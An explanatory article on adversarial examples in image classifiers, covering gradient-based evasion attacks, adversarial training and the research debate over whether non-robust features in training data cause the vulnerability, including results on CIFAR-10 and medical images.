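# How weaknesses in training data make deep learning models open to adversarial inputs

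## What is an adversarial input, and how can training data be at fault?

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases come from image recognition. An attacker can take a photograph that a network labels correctly and change its colour values by amounts too small for a person to notice, causing the network to give it an unrelated label, often with high confidence. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, point to the same weakness in speech recognition, text classification and malware detection. Researchers call this kind of attack evasion, as opposed to poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. An evasion attacker doesn't change the training data, but the model learned its behaviour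 from that data, so the data may be part of the reason the attack works.

Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as the list of numbers that makes up an image, computes a score for each of a fixed set of labels, and returns the label with the highest score. A deep neural network computes these scores through many layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers fit the parameters to a training set, a collection of labelled inputs. Most experiments on adversarial inputs use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and 10,000 are held back for testing.

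Standard training looks for the parameters θ that make the average error small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here x is an input, y is its label, D is the distribution the examples come from, and L is the loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. In practice, the average is over the training set.

The formula does not separate good reasons for choosing a label from bad ones. If a faint regularity in the pixels makes one label slightly more likely, relying on it lowers the average loss, so training pushes the parameters towards relying on it, whether or not a person could see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. The formula also does not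 constrain how a network behaves on inputs that never occur. Two networks can have the same average loss on ordinary photographs and behave quite differently on inputs a short distance away, where there are no training examples.

### The attacker's budget

An attacker free to change anything could paste in a picture of a different object, so researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. For an image x that the model correctly puts in class c, an adversarial input is a valid image z that lies within distance ε of x and for which the model gives its highest score to a class other than c.

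A norm measures the distance between the original input and the altered one. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 therefore lets each value move by at most 8 of the original steps, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each), and the attacker may change all of them at once, each in whichever direction does most to cause an error.

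The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The common L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a change of only about 2.3 steps out of 255 to every value in the image, or about 127 steps to a single value. Changing every value by the full L-infinity budget of 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74. Neither norm measures what a person would notice. Machado and colleagues explain that researchers use them anyway because human vision is hard to put into a formula.

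Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, because adding a better attack can lower it but never raise it.

### Discovery and early explanations

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found these inputs by searching for the smallest change to an image, measured in L2, that would make the network output a chosen wrong label. They succeeded, at least approximately, for every sample on every network they studied. The direction of the change mattered more than its size. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while tailored changes about one-sixteenth that size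 reduced it to zero.

Transfer, in which an adversarial input made against one model also fools another, was more surprising. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial inputs against one small network, and 20.3% of them fooled a second network with smaller layers. Random noise of greater magnitude never fooled that second network. They also split the MNIST training set into two non-overlapping halves, trained networks on each, and again found that a sizeable fraction of adversarial inputs transferred. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute with them directly. Transfer is useful to attackers who lack that knowledge, because they can mount a black-box attack by building adversarial inputs against a substitute model of their own and hoping that they transfer.

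This is also evidence that overfitting, an early suspected cause, does not fully explain adversarial inputs. An overfitted network has memorised quirks of its particular training examples and behaves erratically between those examples. If that were the only cause, networks trained on different samples should fail on different inputs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that overfitting was not enough. They suspected that which inputs a network gets wrong depends on the distribution its training data come from, but they could not say how.

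Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put the blame on the model. Suppose a score is just a weighted sum of the input values. The attacker nudges every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each nudge is tiny, but all of them push the score the same way, so with n values and an average weight of size m the score moves by εmn. That total grows with n while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the popular designs behave almost linearly around any given input, because designs of that kind are easier to train. If so, one step should be enough to break them, and they built an attack that takes exactly one, the fast gradient sign method:

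$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the input changes. This attack takes little compute, and on MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, it raised one deep network's error rate to 89.4%.

The one-step attack works, but the explanation must be something looser than strict local linearity. In measurements reported in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the network, which bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. Neither of the early explanations, overfitting and linearity, gives the content of the dataset much of a role. Overfitting concerns how closely the model fits its sample, and linearity concerns the model's shape.

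### Stronger attacks, and training against them

One step is crude. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for a repeated version, projected gradient descent or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step has overshot the budget, and repeats:

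$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π the move back into the permitted region.

They then built the attack into training. Adversarial training replaces the average loss with the average of the worst loss the attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

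The inner maximum is the attack on each example, where δ is the perturbation, and the outer minimum is the training. PGD attacks each batch of images, and the optimiser then updates the parameters on the attacked images with their correct labels. Because each attack targets the current parameters, the network cannot succeed by memorising a fixed list of bad inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained in a similar way with their one-step attack, and cut the 89.4% error rate to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, networks trained on one-step attacks had no resistance to PGD.

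Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training, but had almost no accuracy under a PGD attack. Adversarial training at a budget of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy to 87.3% and raised robust accuracy to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The adversarially trained network did better against transferred attacks, with 64.2% accuracy on PGD inputs made on an independently trained copy.

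PGD can fail, which makes a weak model look strong. Croce and Hein attribute this partly to its fixed step size and partly to the loss it usually uses. When a model is extremely confident, that loss becomes so flat that the computed gradient rounds to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Dividing all of the model's scores by a constant doesn't change its decisions, but it lets the attack work. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The other two are FAB, a gradient attack that searches for the smallest change that crosses into another class, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower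 robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Robustness gains measured with PGD alone therefore call for caution, including gains that researchers credit to better data.

Most other defences have fared badly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how one group got past seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference, and another broke thirteen more from the following two years. Adversarial training has held up, but it scales poorly with model size, does not carry over from one type of budget to another, and lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures that loss across 186 catalogued models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most robust of them has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best standard model has 99.5% clean accuracy.

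### When are the data to blame?

Researchers can test whether the data cause the vulnerability by changing the dataset, keeping the model and training method the same, and seeing whether the vulnerability changes.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) came close to running this test in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They raised the saturation of the CIFAR-10 images by pushing every colour value towards 0 or 1, which leaves the objects recognisable. They then trained and tested on the new images with the same network design and adversarial training. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7% on heavily saturated ones, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Pushing the values towards mid-grey instead cut robust accuracy to 33.0%. Under standard training, clean accuracy barely changed between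 the original and heavily saturated images, so saturation had not simply made the task easier.

That is a large effect from a change most people would call cosmetic. However, the test images changed along with the training images, which could have made them harder to attack, since a pixel value already at 0 can only go up. Ding and colleagues checked this by letting the attack move pixel values outside the valid range, and found that this limit did not explain the difference in robustness. Saturation also moves the classes further apart, and distance between classes is correlated with robustness, but they were able to build versions of MNIST with equal distances and unequal robustness. Their results are good evidence that the data affect robustness, but they do not establish which property of the data is responsible.

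Ilyas and colleagues ran a stricter version. They altered only the training images, used standard training, and tested on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. The resulting models had some robustness, though the amount depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and found robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

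Showing that a change to the data improves robustness doesn't rule out the training method as a cause. Mądry and colleagues in effect ran the reverse test. They kept CIFAR-10 and changed the training objective, and robust accuracy rose from almost nothing to 45.8%. By the same logic, the training method is a cause too. Data, model and method produce the vulnerability together, and changing any of them can reduce it. It is therefore usually too strong to call the data "the cause", but an experiment can support the claim that they are one cause and account for a given number of percentage points of robust accuracy at a particular perturbation budget.

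A network can be vulnerable to adversarial inputs without any training data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves this for convolutional networks, the classic design for images, with random weights. For typical inputs with d values, a single gradient step flips the network's two-way decision with probability at least 0.95. The length of that step is only about 1/√d of the input's own length, up to a constant factor. For an image of CIFAR-10 size, 1/√d is about 1/55. Such a small step is enough because the network's output is close to zero, while its slope is not close to zero and barely changes nearby. The proof requires smooth activation functions and layers that narrow from input to output. It rules out training data as the whole cause of vulnerability, but because a random network can't classify usefully, it leaves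 open how training on real data increases or reduces that vulnerability.

Researchers have blamed many properties of data for making models vulnerable to adversarial inputs. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on the subject, most of which experimented only on images. The weaknesses covered here are non-robust features (patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse), high-dimensional inputs with many irrelevant directions, wrong labels, class imbalance, and misleading patterns, whether they got in by accident or an attacker planted them as a backdoor.

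## What are non-robust features, and how do we know models use them?

A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary inputs but that an attacker can reverse with a change within the perturbation budget. In Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning*, Andrew Ilyas informally contrasts a dog's floppy ear with a very faint pattern that indicates the class. The ear is a robust feature because it still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels. The faint pattern is non-robust because small changes can hide it or make it resemble another class's pattern.

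Ilyas and colleagues claim that real datasets contain such faint patterns, that standard training makes networks rely on them, and that adversarial inputs can work by reversing them. If so, a network's vulnerability comes partly from the same patterns as its accuracy, and the network will still be vulnerable after a developer fixes overfitting. The claim is hard to test directly because nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so they tested it indirectly by building new training sets in which only some kinds of feature predict the label.

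### Useful, robust and non-robust

The formal definitions assume two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that takes an input x and returns a number, such as the brightness of one pixel or a score for how furry an animal looks. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, so that a feature can't look important just because its numbers are large.

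A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\;\ge\;\rho$$

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign and negative when they differ, so its average measures how closely the feature follows the label. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still follows the label after the attacker's worst change:

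$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may make to x, and inf is the lowest value of y·f(x+δ) over that set. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. It correlates with the label on ordinary data, but an attacker can make it correlate with the opposite label. Because the definition includes Δ, whether a feature is robust depends on the norm and the perturbation size allowed.

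A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and returns the sign of the total. In standard training, how much a feature helps lower the loss depends on its usefulness ρ, not on γ. In adversarial training, relying on a non-robust feature causes errors, so training reduces its weight.

### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial dataset simple enough to work through by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input value, the strong feature, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The remaining d values are weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. For example, d might be 900 and η might be 0.1.

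A single weak feature is of little use on its own, since its sign matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 cancels most of the noise. The average still has mean 0.1y, but its standard deviation is 1/√900, or about 0.033. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

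An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.2 can shift each weak feature against the label, moving its mean from 0.1y to −0.1y. The average of the weak features then centers three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so its sign is right only 0.13% of the time. No single value looks unusual, because 0.2 is only a fifth of each value's ordinary spread. The same attack cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, so that feature is still right 95% of the time.

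After rescaling, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.70 under the attack, so it is robustly useful by the formal definition. The average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, but the attack changes that to −0.95, so it is useful but non-robust.

Standard training on this dataset heavily favours the weak features. Measured in log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up, the strong feature contributes about 2.9 units for or against a label, while the 900 weak features together typically contribute about 18. The most accurate possible classifier therefore follows the weak features in nearly every case where they disagree with the strong one, and its robust accuracy is close to zero.

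Tsipras and colleagues prove that on this dataset no classifier can escape the conflict. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy at a budget of 2η is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%.

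The reason is that an attacked input looks exactly like a clean input from the other class. Suppose an input has label +1 and a correct strong feature. The attack gives its weak features the values typical of label −1, so it looks like a clean −1 input whose strong feature is wrong. Only 5% of clean inputs have a wrong strong feature, but a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four-fifths of them right by predicting the opposite of the label the strong feature indicates. It will do the same on at least four-fifths of the attacked inputs whose strong feature is correct, so it misclassifies them, and inputs with a correct strong feature make up 95% of the total.

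A different training objective would help, but more data would not, since the proof holds for a training set of any size. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak features are slightly more informative (η of at least 4/√d), a standard linear classifier has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. They also prove that in this setting an adversarially trained linear classifier relies on the strong feature and has an accuracy of p on both clean and attacked inputs.

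Real images contain something similar, at least for linear classifiers. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that a standard linear classifier gives weight even to pixels that are only weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignores pixels below a certain correlation. They also got a robust classifier from standard training by restricting it to the well-correlated pixels. As they included more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

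Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for the same structure in CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs. Goh split the images into their main directions of variation and plotted how useful and how robust each one was. Fine-grained directions were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no single direction was clearly useful and non-robust. But adding together many fragile directions, each nearly useless alone, produced a feature that was useful and non-robust, which is the arrangement Tsipras and colleagues had assumed.

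### Removing non-robust features from the training images

Deep networks compute features that are much harder to inspect than pixels, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to pick the features. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, but also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, into nine kinds of animal. They used a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and limited the attacks to L2 changes of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger Restricted ImageNet images.

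They call their first new dataset "robustified". Its purpose is to keep the features that a robust network uses and make all others useless for predicting the label. The procedure for CIFAR-10 was:

1. Train a network adversarially. The numbers in its second-to-last layer are the features it uses, because the final layer only takes weighted sums of them.
2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
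3. Adjust the pixels of the starting image over 1,000 small steps, until the robust network's second-to-last layer gives nearly the same numbers for it as for the original image.
4. Store the result with the original image's label.

Suppose the original is a frog and the starting point is a truck. The finished image has the frog features that the robust network responds to. Any pattern it does not respond to should stay as it was in the truck. Since the starting images are chosen at random, those leftover patterns are unrelated to the labels, and a new network gains nothing by learning them. This assumes that adjusting the robust network's features does not change the others, which Ilyas and colleagues could not check directly.

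They also built a control set the same way, but with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one, to check whether the reconstruction process itself made images easier to learn robustly. They then trained new networks on each set and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
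|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified images gave 48.20% robust accuracy at the smaller budget, compared with 4.49% for standard training on the originals. The control gave less than 1%, so the robustness came from the robust network's features and not from the reconstruction. Ilyas and colleagues tried attacks of up to 2,500 steps and a second loss function, and none lowered the accuracy by more than two points. They got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to make the images, so the images were not just encoding one network's parameters.

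The experiment shows that standard training does not produce a vulnerable network on every dataset. The training method still matters, because an adversarially trained network was used to select which features to keep. The robustness is also only partial. Even at the smaller budget it is well below what adversarial training achieves, and at larger budgets it almost disappears, as the replication by Crawford and colleagues found.

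Part of the shortfall comes from the mismatch between training and test images. At the 0.25 budget, the new network had 77.33% robust accuracy on its training images and 62.49% on test images converted the same way, but only 48.27% on ordinary test images.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

The robustified set shows what happens when non-robust features no longer predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues also made training sets in which only non-robust features predict the correct label.

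They began with a standard network and gave each training image a target class. They used a 100-step PGD attack to alter each image, within the budget, until the network assigned it to its target class, then stored the altered image with that class as its label. For example, a photograph of a dog, altered so that the network classifies it as a cat, is labelled a cat in the new training set. To a person it still looks like a dog, and every image made this way looks mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these images with standard training and tested it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

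They chose the targets in two ways, which test different things. With random targets, a dog is as likely to get one label as another. Floppy ears then barely help predict the label, so the model has to learn mainly from the attack's changes. The random-target set tests whether these changes alone contain enough information to classify real photographs.

With fixed targets, each class gets the label of the next class in the list, so every dog in CIFAR-10 is labeled "frog". A network could fit the whole training set by using robust features, such as floppy ears, to predict these shifted labels, but it would then get nearly every test image wrong. The fixed-target set therefore tests whether standard training picks up non-robust features even when robust ones fit the training labels just as well.

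| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy | CIFAR-10, replication by Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet, because guessing would score only 10% on CIFAR-10, while the groups in Restricted ImageNet are very unequal. Of the 203 ImageNet classes it draws on, 118 are dogs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" could score more than half.

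These results help decide between two accounts of what an attack does, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues set out in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). On the first account, the attack exploits a network's oversensitivity to a pattern unrelated to the classes in real photographs. On the second, the pattern does help to classify real photographs, and the attack reverses it. If the first account were the whole truth, a network trained on the altered images would learn a meaningless pattern and do no better than guessing on real ones. The network did far better than that, so at least some of what the attack adds must also occur in unaltered photographs and predict their class.

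The fixed-target network had learned both kinds of pattern. Ilyas and colleagues found that it scored 43.7% against the true labels and 16.2% against the shifted labels, under which a dog counts as a frog. So it relied more on the non-robust patterns than on the visible ones, although both fitted its training labels.

They also repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network directing the attack. Changes of the same size barely affect that network's decisions, so they should not create strong non-robust features of the target class. With fixed targets, the new network scored 5.8% against the true labels and 65.5% against the shifted ones, having learned, for example, to label dogs as frogs. Small changes to the pixels are thus not enough to produce the effect, and it matters which network directs them.

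Networks trained on the random-target and fixed-target images scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the original results are unlikely to be a quirk of one heavily used test set.

The experiment is evidence that standard networks respond to non-robust features, since the attack changed the first network's output by adding them, and that these features are informative enough to classify thousands of new photographs. It does not measure how much of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from them. The 63.3% is the accuracy a new network reached when robust features were nearly useless, but a network trained on ordinary photographs can use both kinds together.

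### Could robust features have leaked in?

The result was surprising enough that *Distill*, an online machine learning journal, invited researchers to examine it. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each reproduced the experiment with their own code. Nakkiran found that the fixed-target result held for both L2 and L-infinity attacks and for many variations in the set-up.

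The main worry about the random-target set is that the attack might also make tiny changes to robust features. Suppose one feature is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the attacker can move it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because a change of 0.1 cannot flip its sign. If the images are labelled at random, so that half the cats and half the dogs are labelled "cat", the feature averages zero for both labels. The attack then moves each image's feature 0.1 towards its new label. Among the images labelled "cat", the real cats have a value of 1.1 and the dogs −0.9, for an average of +0.1. The images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network could learn from this small difference that positive values mean "cat", which is a perfect rule for unaltered photographs. The new network would then do well on the test set by using a robust feature.

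Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this could matter. Goh trained a linear classifier adversarially on CIFAR-10 and used its ten class scores as features, since the robustness of a linear feature is easy to calculate exactly. A new linear classifier, given only these ten features and trained on the random-target set, reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak is proportionally larger than Goh's comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, because a deep network could extract robust features that a linear one cannot. The random-target set that Ilyas and colleagues made with an adversarially trained network also suggests leakage, since it gave 25.2% accuracy when non-robust features should have contributed little.

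Fixed targets mostly solve this problem. In the same example, every cat is now labeled "dog" and every dog "cat". The attack can move a cat's feature from 1 to 0.9 and a dog's from −1 to −0.9, but no further. A network that uses this feature will learn that positive values mean "dog", which is wrong on every unaltered photograph, so a leaked robust feature lowers test accuracy. Consistent with this, Goh found that the ten robust features gave 6.81% accuracy on the fixed-target set, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target result.

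Fixed targets also help with a gap in the formal definition, which Goh found in the comment on linear features. A mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one can count as useful and non-robust, even though its usefulness comes entirely from the robust part and its fragility entirely from the useless part. If networks relied only on such mixtures, attacks would reverse just the useless part. A network trained on the fixed-target images would then connect the robust part with the wrong label and fail on the test set. Since the network succeeded, it must have learned some patterns that are useful and fragile in themselves. No one had yet written a definition that separates those patterns from the mixtures, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that their experiments support a stronger claim than their definitions can express.

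The fixed-target accuracy is therefore the number to rely on. It is 43.7% in the original and 33.4% in the 2026 replication, both well above guessing but much less striking than the random-target result.

### Why attacks transfer

Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial inputs transfer between models. In the example with 900 weak features, the attacker moves every weak feature against the label, which does not depend on the parameters of a particular classifier. The attack works on any classifier that relies on the weak features, and standard training on any large sample of the data will produce one. This would account for Szegedy and colleagues' puzzling observation that adversarial inputs transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, since both halves contain the same weak patterns.

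Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation with five network architectures. They trained each one on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on the ordinary test set. High accuracy means that the architecture readily learns the non-robust features that the ResNet-50 uses. They then trained the same architectures on the original photographs and measured how often adversarial inputs made against a ResNet-50 fooled each one. These transferred attacks more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the fixed-target images. The pattern also held when an attack counted as successful only if the second network gave the exact wrong label the attacker wanted.

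Five points are weak statistical evidence, and architectures differ in many ways besides the features they learn. But a result from Nakkiran (2019) adds a sixth point that fits the trend. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* describes adversarial inputs that do not transfer, and new networks trained on them learn almost nothing useful. So some adversarial inputs don't use non-robust features at all, and the explanation covers only those that transfer. Engstrom and colleagues stress that they never claimed all adversarial inputs use such features.

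### The data's distance and the attacker's distance

Ilyas and colleagues explain, for a simple case, why patterns that separate the classes so well are so easy to reverse. In this case, each of the two classes is a cloud of points with a bell-curve spread, and both clouds have the same shape.

Suppose two classes differ on two measurements. On measurement A, the class averages are +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On measurement B, they are +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A separates the classes by 4 standard deviations and B by 10, so an accurate classifier relies mostly on B. One standard deviation is only 0.02 in B but 0.5 in A, yet an L2 limit on the attacker counts changes of the same size equally in either measurement. Changing B by 0.12 is enough to flip the classification of a typical input, while changing A by 0.12 has almost no effect.

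The general result is that vulnerability arises where distance measured in standard deviations of the data differs from the attacker's measure of distance. For a given total variance, the attacker gains least when the data vary equally in every direction, because the two measures then agree up to scale. When they disagree, the directions in which the data hardly vary can serve as non-robust features.

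The same pattern can therefore be vulnerable to one attacker and robust to another. The 900 weak features all vary equally, and an attacker who can change each value by 0.2 can completely reverse their average. An attacker limited to a total L2 change of 0.5 has to spread it over all 900 values, which moves each by less than 0.02 and lowers the average's accuracy only from 99.87% to 99.38%.

In the bell-curve case, adversarial training leaves the class averages unchanged but alters the spread that the classifier assumes, so its measure of distance combines the one that fits the data with the one that limits the attacker. The classifier then treats measurement B as noisier than it is and relies on it less, and this effect grows with the attacker's budget. Because B is informative, relying on it less can reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

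Whether a classifier must lose accuracy to become robust depends on the data. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues it must, because no classifier is both accurate and robust. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training produces one that is accurate and fragile. The data in this example contain a fragile feature, but the training method makes the classifier use it.

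### The effect on medical and ordinary images

Most of this evidence comes from small photographs of animals and vehicles, but Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, looked for non-robust features in five medical datasets. The datasets come from the MedMNIST collection, which covers tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and used an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Because some diagnoses are much more common than others, they report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that all classes count equally.

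They first repeated the random-target experiment. The new networks scored well above chance on all five datasets. They reached 59.24% accuracy on the tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Because the targets were random, some of that accuracy may come from leaked robust features, as Goh objected. The study did not include a fixed-target version, which would have shown how much.

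Next they trained networks to rely less on non-robust features, using a form of adversarial training that balances performance on clean and attacked images. Performance on clean images fell by 2 to 12 percentage points. On images degraded by blur, noise, compression and changes of contrast, performance improved on every dataset except the chest X-rays, in some cases by a large margin.

| Dataset | Training | Clean images | Degraded images |
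|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Under AutoAttack, the standard networks classified almost nothing correctly, while the adversarially trained ones kept an accuracy of 57% to 74%. The overall pattern was the same at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

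Hospitals probably encounter degraded images more often than attackers, so the 33-point gain on degraded retinal scans may matter more than the 10-point loss on clean ones. But the degradation was artificial, and the standard networks weren't trained on degraded images. Such training might have closed part of the gap more easily. Adversarial training also changes more than a network's use of non-robust features, so dropping those features may not have caused the whole gain.

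Non-robust features can also mislead a network on clean images. A feature counts as useful if it follows the label on average, so it can still be wrong on particular images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the standard network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 4.28%.

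Zhang and colleagues then removed the finest detail from the photographs. On photographs that only the standard network had classified correctly, its accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7%, which suggests that it had been relying on fine detail. On those that only the adversarially trained network had classified correctly, a milder version of the same filter raised the standard network's accuracy from 0% to 31.8%, so fine detail may have been causing some of its errors. Part of this contrast comes from how the photographs were selected, since accuracy can only fall from 100% and only rise from 0%. Many of the photographs may also lie close to the boundary between two classes, where almost any change can alter the answer. Cropping away a 2% border moved about a third of the photographs out of the group that only the adversarially trained network got right, but others moved in, so the group's size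 stayed nearly constant.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues took the fine detail from photographs that had misled the standard network and put it into photographs that both networks classified correctly. The transplanted detail produced the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time. When they put the detail back into the photograph it came from, the original mistake returned 99.9% of the time. At least for this kind of error, the effect of the misleading pattern depends on the rest of the image. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) likewise argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that robust and non-robust features are entangled in trained networks, which makes it harder to separate the two kinds cleanly in a dataset.

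## Are non-robust features a property of the data or of the model?

The experiments with images that look mislabelled showed that networks can learn from non-robust features, but researchers disagree about where those features come from. Ilyas and colleagues hold that these fragile patterns lie in the data. Nakkiran and others point to attacks that exploit the faults of one trained network. A third view, from research on how networks store information, is that the statistics of the data and the network's limited storage capacity together produce the weakness.

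### The case for the data

Standard training on the robustified images produced a partly robust network, even though the network design, the optimiser and the number of parameters all stayed the same. The data must therefore contribute something, and Engstrom and colleagues use this result to argue against blaming any single part of the training recipe, such as one of those three.

Non-robust features depend on both the data and the model. A dataset can contain a predictive but fragile pattern that only some network designs can learn, and a network that can't learn it would be safe from attacks on that pattern.

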